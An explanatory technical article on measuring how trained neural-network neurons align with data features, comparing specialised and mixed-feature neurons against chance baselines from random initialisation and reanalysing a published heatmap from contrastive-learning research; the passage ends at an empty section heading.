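# Lucky and mixed-feature neurons: telling trained specialisation from chance alignment

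## What it means for a neuron to align with a feature

An artificial neural network consists of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step until the network does its task well. Researchers often ask which properties of the data a trained neuron responds to. They call a neuron specialised when one property dominates its weights, and mixed-feature, or polysemantic, when several properties have a substantial share.

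Both labels need a comparison with chance. Random weights already align slightly with every property of the data, and more with some than others, so a large weight on one property is not enough to show that training put it there.

### Weights, features and cosines

A neuron has an input vector x and a weight vector w, each with d1 entries, where d1 is the neuron's input dimension. The neuron computes the inner product w · x (the sum of the products of matching entries) and then applies a nonlinearity. A common one, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (Liao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version with a threshold b. Its output is zero when w · x lies between −b and b. Outside that range, the output is the amount by which the absolute value of w · x exceeds b, with the sign of w · x.

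A feature is a property that some inputs have and others lack. Its feature direction is the unit vector f in the neuron's input space that stands for it, in the sense that an input with the feature contains some multiple of f. The alignment of the neuron with the feature is the cosine of the angle between w and f:

cos(w, f) = (w · f) / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w. The cosine ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero when the two vectors are perpendicular. Doubling every weight changes the neuron's output but not its alignment.

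Suppose a neuron has three inputs and the data has two features, with directions M1 = (1, 0, 0) and M2 = (0, 1, 0). The third axis carries only noise. If the neuron's weights are w = (6, 3, 2), their norm is ‖w‖ = √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7.

| Direction | Inner product with w | Cosine | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 6 | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 | 36/49 ≈ 0.73 |
| Feature 2 | 3 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | 9/49 ≈ 0.18 |
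| Noise axis | 2 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 | 4/49 ≈ 0.08 |

The squared cosines add up to one, by the Pythagorean theorem, because the three directions are perpendicular and span the space. Each squared cosine is therefore the fraction of the neuron's squared weight length that lies along its direction. The cosines themselves are not fractions of the squared length. A cosine of 0.43 is half of 0.86, but the fraction it corresponds to is only a quarter as large. The two scales are easy to confuse. Liao and colleagues count neurons with an absolute cosine above 0.3 in one experiment and plot squared cosines in another. A cosine of 0.3 gives a squared cosine of only 0.09, while a squared cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an absolute cosine of about 0.55.

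Squaring also discards the sign. This matters little with the two-sided nonlinearity, since reversing all the weights only reverses the sign of the output. But the sign is important with an ordinary ReLU, because a neuron that points away from a feature gives no output when that feature appears alone.

Squared cosines can be read as fractions only when the features are at right angles to one another. If the feature directions were (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), a neuron lying along (1, 0) would have a squared cosine of 1 with the first feature and 0.64 with the second, and these would add up to 1.64.

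Alignment describes a neuron's weights, but the neuron's responses also depend on its threshold. If the example neuron has a two-sided threshold of b = 4, an input equal to M1 yields an inner product of 6 and an output of 2. An input equal to M2 yields an inner product of 3 and an output of 0, even though feature 2 accounts for 18% of the squared weight length. Feature 2 still affects the output when feature 1 is also present, raising it from 2 to 5.

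### Random starting weights

Initialisation is the choice of weights before training begins. If two neurons in such a layer started with the same weights and thresholds, they would receive the same updates and remain identical, so programmers draw the weights at random. Theoretical work usually draws each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and a small variance σ0².

A vector of this kind has no preferred direction. Its inner product with any fixed unit vector is normal with mean zero and variance σ0². Because a normal variable is exactly zero with probability zero, every neuron starts with some overlap, positive or negative, with every feature. The overlap is small relative to the neuron's length, because the squared length is about σ0²d1 and each of the d1 directions contributes only about σ0² on average.

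Small overlaps matter because training multiplies them. Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, analyse a one-layer network and find that early updates along a feature direction are roughly proportional to the neuron's existing overlap with that feature. The overlaps therefore grow exponentially, and when they grow at equal rates, the ratio between them stays the same. *Random Feature Amplification* (2022) names this effect in a different setting, where the data fall into four clusters and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, turns weak random correlations between neurons and cluster centres into strong ones.

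### Data with known features

For photographs or text nobody has a complete list of the feature directions. Theorists get round this by generating artificial data from directions that they choose themselves. Their usual recipe is the sparse coding model:

x = Mz + ξ

The columns of the matrix M are the d feature directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. They span the feature subspace, which is usually much smaller than the input space. The vector z holds the strength of each feature in this input, and nearly all its entries are zero (hence "sparse"). The last term, ξ, is random noise in all d1 input dimensions.

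In Wen and Li's version, each entry of z is −1, 0 or 1, and the chance that a given entry is nonzero is of order (log log d)/d, so an input contains only a handful of features however many exist. The noise vector is far longer than the signal Mz, but it is spread over so many dimensions that its component along any one feature direction is at most of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. A feature that is present contributes a component of size 1. A neuron aligned with that feature's direction can therefore detect it even though the input as a whole is mostly noise.

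Neuroscientists first proposed sparse coding as a model of the visual system, and later researchers applied it to images and to words with several meanings. The details vary between papers. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove their main results with as many features as input dimensions, whereas one experiment by Liao and colleagues has 500 input dimensions and nine features. Liao and colleagues also let features differ in frequency, with majority features occurring often in the training data and minority features rarely.

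Whoever generates data from this model knows the feature directions and can calculate every alignment exactly. However, the model is less realistic, and Wen and Li suggest that a hierarchical version, which would require deeper networks, would suit real images better.

### Three questions about one neuron

Statements that a neuron "has aligned with a feature" tend to conflate three questions, which can have different answers for the same neuron. To separate them in the three-dimensional example, suppose the neuron with weights (6, 3, 2) started from (2, 1, 2), so that training tripled both feature components and left the noise component unchanged.

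In this example, training moved the neuron towards the features. The feature subspace accounted for 5/9 (56%) of the squared weight length at the start and 45/49 (92%) afterwards. Wen and Li describe a stage like this at the start of training, in which the feature components grow while the rest of the weight vector stays nearly fixed. Liao and colleagues describe the same stage and end it at the step where the feature subspace accounts for at least half of a neuron's squared length.

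Such movement is not guaranteed. Both papers study contrastive learning, a method that trains a network to give similar outputs for two related inputs and dissimilar outputs for unrelated ones. Wen and Li prove that if the two related inputs are identical copies, noise dominates what the network learns, and almost all of each neuron's squared length ends up outside the feature subspace even though the training loss falls close to zero. To prevent this, they split each input's coordinates at random into two complementary sets and use the two partial inputs as the related pair. Each feature spreads over many coordinates and so appears in both partial inputs, while the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other.

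How far a neuron's weights move during training is weak evidence of whether the neuron has aligned with a feature. Allen-Zhu and Li compared trained weight vectors with their starting values in two image-recognition networks and report absolute cosines of roughly 0.2 or less for most neurons, so those neurons had clearly changed direction. But neurons that training drives toward noise also move away from their starting values.

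In the example, training did not concentrate the neuron on one feature. Feature 1 held 4/5 of the part inside the feature subspace at the start, and it still holds 4/5 (36/45) after training. Someone who saw only the trained weights might credit training with a preference that came from the random initialization. If further training took the weights to (18, 3, 2), feature 1's share would rise to 324/333, about 97%, and training would then have concentrated the neuron on feature 1.

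In Wen and Li's analysis, this happens in a later stage, as the threshold b rises. A neuron receives no update from an input that leaves it below its threshold, so its weak overlaps with features stop reinforcing themselves while its strong ones keep growing. If its overlaps with several features stay strong enough, the neuron ends up mixed. Training has therefore moved a mixed-feature neuron towards its features, just as it moves a specialised one, so the neuron is neither untrained nor random.

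Telling whether chance decided which feature the neuron got requires the starting weights as well as the trained ones, or a second training run from a different random draw. In the example, feature 1 started with a two-to-one lead over feature 2 and kept it. Liao and colleagues outline a proof that this is typical in their model, where each neuron ends up aligned with features that already had some alignment with it at initialisation. However, a feature in the same model grows faster the more often it occurs in the data, so a common feature may overtake a rare one that started ahead.

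The low cosines that Allen-Zhu and Li report are compatible with such a role for the starting weights. If a neuron ends exactly along a feature direction, its cosine with its own starting weights equals the cosine between those starting weights and the feature. In a high-dimensional space, that cosine is small even for a neuron with an exceptional head start. The weight vector can therefore turn through nearly a right angle during training even though the initial draw determined its final direction.

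### How "lucky" came to mean specialised

In the research literature, a lucky neuron is one whose random starting weights favour one feature strongly enough for training to make it specialise in that feature. This is almost the opposite of the ordinary sense, in which a lucky alignment is a fluke that a careful analyst discards.

The usage goes back to Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Luck Matters*. They studied a "student" network that learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network that has fewer neurons (nodes). Assuming, among other things, that the teacher's nodes overlap little, they proved that a student node that starts close to a teacher node quickly converges to it. In the two-layer case, the outgoing weights of all but a small set of these "lucky" nodes shrink to zero. They offered this as an explanation of "lottery tickets", small parts of a network that train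 well from their original starting weights but much worse from fresh random ones.

The experiments support the idea with a qualification. The student nodes that ended up matching a teacher node best had ranked high early on, but particularly after the first epoch, when training had already changed the weights. This supports an early lead more clearly than it supports luck at the very start, which is a stronger claim. The experiments also measured alignment differently from the definition above, by correlating the nodes' outputs instead of comparing weight vectors with feature directions.

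Tian and co-authors brought the phrase "lucky nodes at initialization" into self-supervised learning in *Understanding Self-supervised Learning with Dual Deep Networks* (2020), with a theorem on how many nodes are enough to get a lucky one. The same year, Allen-Zhu and Li applied the idea to features of the data instead of teacher nodes, and described features as emerging from random initialisation by winning lottery tickets. Wen and Li then called a neuron-feature pair lucky if its squared overlap at initialisation exceeds a set threshold. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses the idea without the word "lucky", and proves that, given enough randomly initialised neurons, every feature has one that starts well aligned with it and only weakly aligned with the other features.

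The term has no single threshold. Wen and Li call a pairing lucky based only on the overlap between the neuron and that feature, whatever overlaps the neuron has with other features. Liao and colleagues use a stricter formal definition, which requires a large starting overlap with one feature and limited overlap with all others. The large overlap must be larger still when the gap in frequency between majority and minority features is wider.

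They also use "lucky" more loosely. In a published heatmap contrasting lucky with mixed-feature neurons, they pick out the lucky ones by their alignment after training, without showing where those neurons started. Such a neuron may well have been lucky in the formal sense, but the trained weights support only the claim that it is specialised.

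## How much alignment chance alone produces

How much alignment chance produces depends on which aspect of a neuron's weights is assumed to be random. In the input-space baseline, the whole weight vector is random, so its squared cosine with any one feature is tiny. In the feature-subspace baseline, training has already moved the weights into the feature subspace and only their direction inside it is random, so large squared cosines are common. For a layer with 500 inputs and nine features, a neuron's expected largest squared cosine is about 55 times higher in the feature-subspace baseline.

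### A random direction in the input space

Take a neuron with n inputs and independent normal starting weights. Every direction is equally likely, so it makes no difference which feature direction f we compare with, and we can turn the axes until f lies along the first one. The squared cosine becomes

cos²(w, f) = g1² / (g1² + g2² + … + gn²)

where g1 to gn are independent standard normal variables. The variance of the weights has dropped out, because it multiplies the top and the bottom alike.

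Each of the n axes has one such ratio. The ratios all have the same distribution and add up to one, so each has a mean of 1/n. With 500 inputs, the mean is 0.002, the figure Liao and colleagues quote for the neurons in their heatmap.

The spread around that mean matters just as much. The squared cosine is one squared normal variable divided by the sum of itself and n − 1 others, so it follows a Beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and has two shape parameters. *High-Probability Guarantees for Random Zeroth-Order Gradient Descent on Smooth Functions* (2026) includes a short proof that the parameters here are 1/2 and (n − 1)/2. The variance is 2(n − 1)/(n²(n + 2)), which for 500 inputs gives a standard deviation of 0.0028, larger than the mean. The distribution is lopsided, with half of all squared cosines below 0.0009 and one in twenty above 0.0077.

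When n is large, the denominator is a sum of many independent terms and stays close to n, so the squared cosine has approximately the same distribution as a squared standard normal variable divided by n. The same distribution appears in the eigenvectors of random matrices, where physicists call it the Porter–Thomas distribution. The textbook *Introduction to Random Matrices* (2017) derives it from the exact density.

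*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the density of the cosine ρ between two random directions in p dimensions, which is proportional to (1 − ρ²)^((p − 3)/2). The angle, suitably rescaled, is already close to normally distributed at five dimensions, and as p grows, nearly all angles are close to 90 degrees.

Large alignments often arise by chance when there are few dimensions. At p = 3 the exponent is zero, so every cosine between −1 and 1 is equally likely. The example neuron with weights (6, 3, 2) had a cosine of 6/7 with feature 1. A random, untrained neuron has a 1/7 chance of an absolute cosine at least that large with a given feature, and a 2/7 chance (29%) of one with either of the two features.

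With 500 inputs, by contrast, a random neuron has about a seven in a trillion chance of passing Liao and colleagues' cut-off of 0.3 on the absolute cosine.

### The largest entry in a table

A table of 24 neurons by nine features has 216 entries. If all the weights are random and there are 500 inputs, about 69 of those entries exceed the mean of 0.002, and the largest is typically near 0.017. The largest entry is therefore typically about eight times the mean even in a network that has learned nothing. Because the mean is the expected value only for an entry chosen in advance, an entry chosen for being the largest should be compared with the largest of equally many random entries.

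Let F(x) be the probability that one squared standard normal variable is at most x. For a single neuron and nine features, treated as perpendicular, the probability that all nine such variables are at most x is F(x)⁹. The mean of the largest is the area under 1 − F(x)⁹, which is 3.64. Dividing by 500 gives an expected largest squared cosine of 0.0073.

For a whole table, one usually wants a level that random entries rarely reach. The probability that at least one of K entries exceeds a level is at most K times the probability that a single entry does, so a level that a single entry exceeds with probability 0.05/K keeps the overall probability at or below 5%. For 216 entries, 0.05/K is 0.00023. A squared standard normal variable exceeds 13.6 with that probability, so the level is 13.6/500, or 0.027.

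| Squared cosine, 500 random weights | Value | As an absolute cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of one entry | 0.002 | 0.045 |
| Level one given entry exceeds 5% of the time | 0.0077 | 0.088 |
| Expected largest of 9 entries | 0.0073 | 0.085 |
| Level any of 9 entries exceeds 5% of the time | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| Level any of 216 entries exceeds 5% of the time | 0.027 | 0.16 |

(The last column is the square root of the one before it.)

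This correction holds even though the entries are not independent. One neuron's squared cosines with perpendicular features cannot add up to more than one, so a large entry limits how large the others can be. Similarly, Cai and colleagues point out that the cosines among a set of random vectors are pairwise independent but not jointly independent.

The same method works for other sizes. With n inputs and K entries, the level is the value that a Beta(1/2, (n − 1)/2) variable exceeds with probability 0.05/K, and most statistics packages can compute it in one line. The normal shortcut is good enough for several hundred inputs, but at 50 inputs and 216 entries it gives 0.27, while the exact value is 0.24. The table below includes 1,024 and 4,096 inputs because *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* gives this as the typical range of language model widths.

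| Inputs n | Mean | 5% level, one entry | 5% level, 216 entries | 5% level, one million entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.076 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 500 | 0.0020 | 0.0077 | 0.027 | 0.058 |
| 1,024 | 0.0010 | 0.0038 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| 4,096 | 0.00024 | 0.00094 | 0.0033 | 0.0072 |

Going from 216 entries to a million only about doubles the level in the larger layers. Cai and colleagues show that, among all pairs of N random vectors in p dimensions, the largest squared cosine is close to (4 log N − log log N)/p when p is large enough relative to log N. There are about N²/2 pairs, so the level rises only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

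With few dimensions, even slow growth leads to large values. Cai and colleagues give an example of 50 vectors in 30 dimensions, where a correlation of 0.615 can arise by chance. The square of that correlation is 0.38, while the mean squared correlation is 0.033.

Looking for the largest entry can also miss a neuron that training has moved. Suppose each of the nine squared cosines is 0.01. None reaches 0.027, or even the 0.015 that applies to a single neuron. But their sum is 0.09, and the sum has its own chance distribution. The fraction of a random vector's squared length that lies in a k-dimensional subspace follows a Beta(k/2, (n − k)/2) distribution, as *An exponential improvement for Ramsey lower bounds* (2025) proves in an appendix. A dissertation on quantum mechanics, *Approximate Consistency and Prediction Algorithms in Quantum Mechanics*, gives its variance and its mean, k/n. For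 nine features and 500 inputs (k = 9, n = 500), the mean is 0.018 and the standard deviation is 0.008, so a sum of 0.09 is far outside what random weights produce. When a neuron's weight may be spread over many features, the sum is the better test of whether training moved it.

### A random direction in the feature subspace

If a neuron's alignment beats the input-space baseline, training must have changed it, but may not have favoured one feature over the others. If all features grow at the same rate in Wen and Li's early stage of training, the neuron ends up in the feature subspace, but its random initialisation determines its direction within that subspace.

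The suitable comparison is therefore a random direction in the nine-dimensional feature subspace. Each feature's share is its squared cosine divided by the sum of the squared cosines over all nine features. For perpendicular features, the shares of a random direction are again ratios of squared normal variables, with nine terms in the denominator instead of 500. Each share follows a Beta(1/2, 4) distribution with mean 1/9. The expected largest of nine squared normals is still 3.64, and dividing by 9 gives an expected top share of 0.40.

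A second measure uses all the shares instead of only the largest, by adding up their squares. The total is 1 if one feature has everything and 1/9 if all nine are equal, so its reciprocal acts as a count of the features that contribute appreciably. *Random matrix analysis of localization properties of Gene co-expression network* (2010) interprets the measure this way and calls it the inverse participation ratio. In d dimensions, the moments of the Beta distribution give each squared share a mean of 3/(d(d + 2)) under chance, so the mean total is 3/(d + 2). *Nonequilibrium quantum states emerging from flippable spins in random networks* (2025) derives the same expression for random eigenvectors. For nine features it is 3/11, or 0.27, equivalent to between three and four features.

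The top share varies widely between random directions. It exceeds one half in 20% of cases, so about five of 24 random neurons would look as though a single feature dominated them. It exceeds 0.64 in 5% of cases. Among 24 random neurons, there is a 5% chance that at least one exceeds 0.83. Averaging over the layer gives a less demanding test. The average top share of 24 independent random directions has a standard error of about 0.025, so an average above roughly 0.45 would be unusual even if no individual neuron stands out.

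| Nine-dimensional feature subspace | Top share |
|---|---|
| Expected for one random direction | 0.40 |
| Exceeded by one given neuron 5% of the time | 0.64 |
| Exceeded by any of 24 neurons 5% of the time | 0.83 |
| Average over 24 neurons, exceeded 5% of the time | 0.45 |

These numbers apply to an untrained neuron too. *Exact probability laws of random inner products* (2026) shows, for complex vectors, that projecting a random vector onto a subspace gives a uniform direction that is independent of the projection's length. The same argument holds for real weights. A neuron with only 1.8% of its squared length in the feature subspace therefore has the same distribution of shares as one that has moved there entirely. A high top share is not evidence that training moved the neuron into the subspace, and a high squared cosine is not evidence that training concentrated it, so a claim of specialisation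 needs both comparisons.

The two baselines give very different results at a cut-off of 0.3. Random weights in 500 dimensions almost never pass it. But if a neuron's weights lie wholly in a subspace spanned by nine features, a random direction in that subspace has an absolute cosine above 0.3 with any given feature 40% of the time. Neurons above 0.3 are therefore good evidence that training has moved weights towards a feature, but their number is a poor estimate of how many neurons are specialised.

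The feature-subspace baseline also does little to show that training produced a mixed-feature neuron, because a random direction in the subspace already mixes several features. If a neuron has a top share of 0.40, its total squared cosine can show that training moved it, but the mixture may be left over from its random initialisation.

Liao and colleagues build this second comparison into their formal definition of a lucky neuron. The favoured feature's starting share must be at least c·(log d)/d, where c is slightly more than twice the squared ratio of the highest to the lowest feature frequency. If all features are equally frequent, c is slightly more than 2. When d is large, the largest of the squares of d standard normal variables is about 2 log d, so this threshold is close to the largest share that any one feature would typically have in a random direction.

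For nine equally common features, the threshold is about 0.49, and roughly a fifth of random starting vectors reach it for some feature. If the most common feature occurs twice as often as the rarest, the threshold rises to 1.95, which is impossible to reach because a share cannot exceed 1. At that ratio, a neuron can qualify only if there are at least 27 features. The definition is meant for a proof about large numbers of features, so it would be a mistake to use its constants in a nine-feature experiment.

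### Where the formulas fail

The input-space baseline assumes that every direction is equally likely at the start. The feature-subspace baseline also assumes that the features are perpendicular and that unselective training affects them equally. Real layers can violate any of these assumptions, and the consequences depend on which one fails.

Correlated features, meaning features whose directions are not perpendicular, barely affect the first baseline. Each entry still has mean 1/n, and the correction for K entries still holds, though it is stricter than necessary because overlapping features tend to have large entries together. However, their squared cosines do not add up to the fraction of the weights' squared length that lies in the feature subspace, so finding that fraction requires projecting the weights onto the subspace.

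Overlap between features also changes the shares. For two perpendicular features in a plane, the expected top share of a random direction is 0.82. For the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine of 0.8, it falls to 0.76, because a direction near one feature is also near the other. If features outnumber dimensions, as *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* assumes for language models, some of them must overlap.

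Slight overlap between feature directions is harmless. When nine directions are drawn at random in 500 dimensions, the largest of their 36 pairwise cosines is typically about 0.10 in absolute value. In *Learning sum of diverse features*, Oko, Song and colleagues (2024) require only that the directions be nearly perpendicular. They note that random directions meet this condition with high probability if the number of features grows more slowly than the square root of the dimension.

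Unequal feature frequencies can seriously distort the second baseline but not the first, which concerns weights that have seen no data. In Liao and colleagues' model, the components for common features grow faster, even if the neuron is not specialising in any of them. Suppose five of nine features are common, and their components have grown so large that the other four are negligible. The neuron then points in a random direction in five dimensions. Its expected top share is 0.55 instead of 0.40, and its summed squared shares average 3/7, or 0.43. A layer with an average top share of 0.50 would be well above the nine-dimensional baseline, but frequency alone might account for the excess.

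The choice of initialisation should not matter much for chance alignment. Oko and colleagues draw starting weights uniformly from the unit sphere, which gives the same distribution of directions as normally distributed weights. Many programs instead draw each weight uniformly from an interval around zero. If a feature direction is spread over many inputs, its dot product with these weights is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is close to normal by the central limit theorem. *Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search* (2025), a paper on similarity search, states such a limit for cosines when the entries are independent and identically distributed with finite variance. Feature directions in Liao and colleagues' data model are spread out in this way, because the model caps every entry at 1/√d1, up to logarithmic factors.

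If the feature is a single input, the terms no longer average out. With uniformly distributed weights, the squared cosine can hardly exceed 3/n, or 0.006 for 500 inputs, because no single weight can be much larger than the rest. The 0.027 level would be far too strict, and a value of 0.01 would be good evidence of training.

Some programs initialise neurons to be perpendicular to one another. This makes the rows of the table dependent but does not change the distribution of any single entry. *Quantum Chaos and Eigenstate Thermalization* (2026) notes that the eigenvectors of a random matrix are also perpendicular to one another, and that this does not affect the distribution of one squared component.

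Weights that are off-centre or correlated tend to favour some directions over others. Cai and colleagues tested for equally likely directions by checking whether the smallest angle between any two vectors in a sample was suspiciously small. They ran the test in five dimensions and set it to raise false alarms at most about 5% of the time. The test rejected normal draws in 4% of simulations and draws from the interval −1 to 1 in 7%. It rejected draws from the interval 0 to 1 in 90%, and normal draws with a correlation of 0.9 in 99%. The exact shape of the distribution mattered much less than whether the entries were centred on zero and independent.

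The number of inputs can also overstate the number of dimensions that count. Gradient descent changes a first-layer neuron's weights by adding multiples of the inputs. If the inputs vary mainly along a few directions, the changes will also lie mainly along those directions, whatever the network is learning. A useful summary is the effective dimension,

n_eff = (λ1 + λ2 + … + λn)² / (λ1² + λ2² + … + λn²)

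where the λs are the variances of the data along its principal axes. If all are equal, n_eff is n. Otherwise it is smaller, and two vectors drawn independently with these variances have an average squared cosine of roughly 1/n_eff.

If 500 inputs have a variance of 10 along ten axes and 0.1 along the other 490, the effective dimension is 22, so the average squared cosine expected by chance is about 0.045. With equal variance in all directions, a whole table of random entries rarely contains a value as high as 0.027.

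One response is to rescale the axes before measuring angles. *Extraction and integration of genetic networks from short-profile omic datasets* (2019) does this for gene data with a "Mahalanobis cosine", which weights each axis by the inverse of the variance along it. However, estimating those variances accurately requires many more data points than dimensions, and the rescaled cosine no longer measures a fraction of the neuron's squared weight length.

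### Baselines by simulation

Simulation handles most of these complications at once, because it uses the layer's own settings instead of assumptions about the layer. It also avoids relying on limiting formulas that can be inaccurate for a finite number of vectors. Cai and colleagues compared their formulas with 200 simulated samples of 50 vectors. In 30 dimensions, one formula for the smallest angle, which assumes that the dimension stays fixed while the number of vectors grows without limit, fitted badly. The theorem behind it is correct, but 50 vectors were too few for 30 dimensions.

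For the input-space baseline the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw a full set of starting weights with the program's actual initialiser, including any scaling or orthogonalisation.
2. Compute the table of squared cosines with the actual feature directions.
3. Record the statistic of interest, such as the largest entry in the table or the largest sum in any row.
4. Repeat many times and compare the trained layer's value with the recorded ones.

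The simulation must use the same statistic as the claim it tests, so if an analyst searched the whole table for its largest entry, the simulation must do the same. If b of B simulated layers equal or exceed the trained value, (b + 1)/(B + 1) is a suitable p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme under the baseline. With 10,000 simulated layers, the estimate of a 5% probability has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. For 24 neurons with 500 inputs each, this takes 120 million random numbers, which an ordinary computer can easily generate.

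The feature-subspace baseline also requires projecting each simulated weight vector onto the span of the actual feature directions, then computing the shares from the projection, to account for overlapping features. Accounting for unequal frequencies requires multiplying each feature's component by the growth that the training model predicts for that frequency before computing the shares. Those growth factors are assumptions, so it is worth repeating the simulation over a plausible range of them. If a neuron's top share is unusual only when all features grow equally, differences in frequency could still explain it.

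## Reading a neuron-by-feature heatmap

A neuron-by-feature heatmap has one row per neuron and one column per feature, and the colour of each cell shows their alignment. A row with one dark cell looks specialised, and a row with several looks mixed. Random directions in the feature subspace produce both kinds of row, so the colours alone are not enough to justify either label.

### The published example

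In their fifth experiment, Liao and colleagues draw a heatmap of the squared cosines between 24 trained neurons, each with 500 inputs, and nine features. Features 0 to 4 are majority features and 5 to 8 are minority features. They compare the entries with 0.002, the mean squared cosine for random weights. Neuron 0 has a value of about 0.3 on feature 4 and, by their description, negligible values on the other eight, so they call it lucky. Neuron 10 has 0.13 on feature 0, 0.18 on feature 2 and 0.15 on feature 7, so they call it mixed. They list six more lucky neurons, all for majority features, and three more mixed ones, and conclude that the patterns closely match their theory.

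The text of that paper quotes only these four values. *On the Training Dynamics of Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Feature Distributions*, an earlier workshop paper from 2025 by Liao, Zhou and colleagues, prints the values for the first 13 neurons of a 30-neuron network with nine features. All four quoted values match, and the seven labelled neurons among the 13 peak on the features named in the later paper. The two heatmaps therefore probably show the same trained network, though neither paper confirms it. The table below shows six of the 13 neurons, one per column.

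| Feature | Neuron 0 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 10 | Neuron 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| F1 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| F2 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| F3 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| F4 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| F5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
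| F6 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| F7 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| F8 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Total (row sum in the heatmap) | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

Neuron 0's other eight entries are larger than "negligible" suggests. Its value on feature 7 is 0.10, which is fifty times the stated baseline and well above 0.027, a level that the largest of 216 random entries rarely exceeds. The eight entries add up to 0.24, or 44% of the neuron's total in the feature subspace.

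### Applying the two baselines

Liao and colleagues compare the entries only with the input-space baseline. The comparisons below are calculated from their printed values and appear in neither paper. Here the entries are treated as squared cosines, as in the captions of both heatmaps.

| Average over 13 neurons | Printed values | Chance | Which part is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row sum | 0.61 | 0.018 | Whole weight vector |
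| Top share | 0.40 | 0.40 | Direction in the feature subspace |
| Gap between the two largest shares | 0.18 | 0.18 | Direction in the feature subspace |
| Sum of squared shares | 0.26 | 0.27 | Direction in the feature subspace |

The row sums leave no doubt that training moved these neurons. They run from 0.44 to 0.78, far beyond the chance value.

There is no evidence that training concentrated the neurons on single features. On all three measures of concentration, the averages match what we would expect if training had moved each neuron into the feature subspace but left its direction there to chance. This would happen if the weights grew at equal rates from random starting values. Two of the 13 neurons have a top share above one half, and random directions would give between two and three such neurons.

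The table also does not establish that any individual neuron is more specialised, or more mixed, than chance would make it. Neuron 0's top share is 0.30/0.54, or 0.56, and about 12% of random directions have a top share at least that high. Neuron 12 is the most concentrated, at 0.63. About 5% of random directions reach that level, and the most concentrated of 13 random directions would reach it about half the time. At the low end, neuron 9 has a top share of 0.25, and about 6% of random directions are that low or lower.

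A modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample this small. With 13 independent neurons, the average top share has a standard error of about 0.034, so it would have to reach roughly 0.46 to be unusual. Rounding to two decimals matters less, since it typically changes a row sum by about 0.01. A more serious problem is that all the rows come from one training run. The neurons share their training data and influence one another through the loss, so they may carry less information than 13 independent draws.

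### Majority and minority features

The neurons are more selective than chance among the five majority features and unusually even among the four minority features, but the two departures roughly cancel in the averages over all nine. With shares recomputed over the majority features alone, the mean sum of squared shares is 0.54, nearly three standard errors above the 0.43 expected for random directions in five dimensions. For the minority features, it is 0.33, about four standard errors below the chance value of 0.50.

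These comparisons deserve less weight than their standard errors suggest. Liao and colleagues defined the two groups in advance, but decided to test them separately only after finding nothing in the nine-feature comparison. Another run could show whether the pattern is real.

The evidence that common features attract the strongest alignments is better. Liao and colleagues report in their workshop paper that neurons have significantly larger projections onto majority features, and the peaks in the heatmap are consistent with this. In 12 of the 13 rows, the largest entry is on a majority feature. The largest value in each column is between 0.22 and 0.37 for majority features and between 0.09 and 0.16 for minority features. If the nine features were interchangeable, the five majority features would have the five highest column maxima with probability 1/126, or 0.8%.

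The average entries differ much less, at 0.076 for majority features and 0.058 for minority features. Feature 3, a majority feature, has the lowest average of all nine.

Feature 3 is also an exception to the workshop paper's claim that each majority feature dominates at least one neuron. It is not the largest entry in any of the 13 printed rows. Its highest value is 0.22, in neuron 5, where feature 4 has 0.37. The later paper names a lucky neuron for feature 3, but it is neuron 13, the first one after the printed rows.

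### Cosines or squared cosines?

All the comparisons of shares depend on whether the entries are cosines or squared cosines, and the workshop heatmap's labels conflict. Liao and colleagues titled it a squared cosine projection but labelled its colour bar "cos θ". If the colour bar is right, the entries are absolute cosines and need to be squared before computing shares.

Squaring the heatmap values reverses the main result. The average top share rises from 0.40 to 0.61, far above the chance value of 0.40. Neuron 0's top share becomes 0.85 and neuron 12's becomes 0.93, which would be unusual even for the best of 24 random neurons. The row sums fall to between 0.06 and 0.19, still well above 0.018. On this reading, training moved the neurons only part of the way into the feature subspace but did concentrate them on single features.

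The captions of both heatmaps suggest that the entries are squared cosines, and so does the comparison with 0.002, which is the mean of a squared cosine. The numbers are ambiguous. Squared cosines of random directions cluster near zero, so with the averages in the table, about 13 of the 65 majority entries and 12 of the 52 minority entries should round to 0.00 if the entries are squared. If they are absolute cosines, about three in each group should. The actual counts are 24 and 2, so the majority columns are closer to squares, while the minority columns look like unsquared cosines. This could also explain why the minority shares seemed so even, because taking square roots makes unequal values more alike.

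Given the captions, the entries are more naturally read as squares, but the printed material does not rule out the alternative. The code that drew the figure would settle this. Until then, the finding that concentration is no higher than chance depends on the captions being correct. The result about majority and minority peaks does not depend on this, because squaring does not change the order of the entries.

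### How the score changes the label

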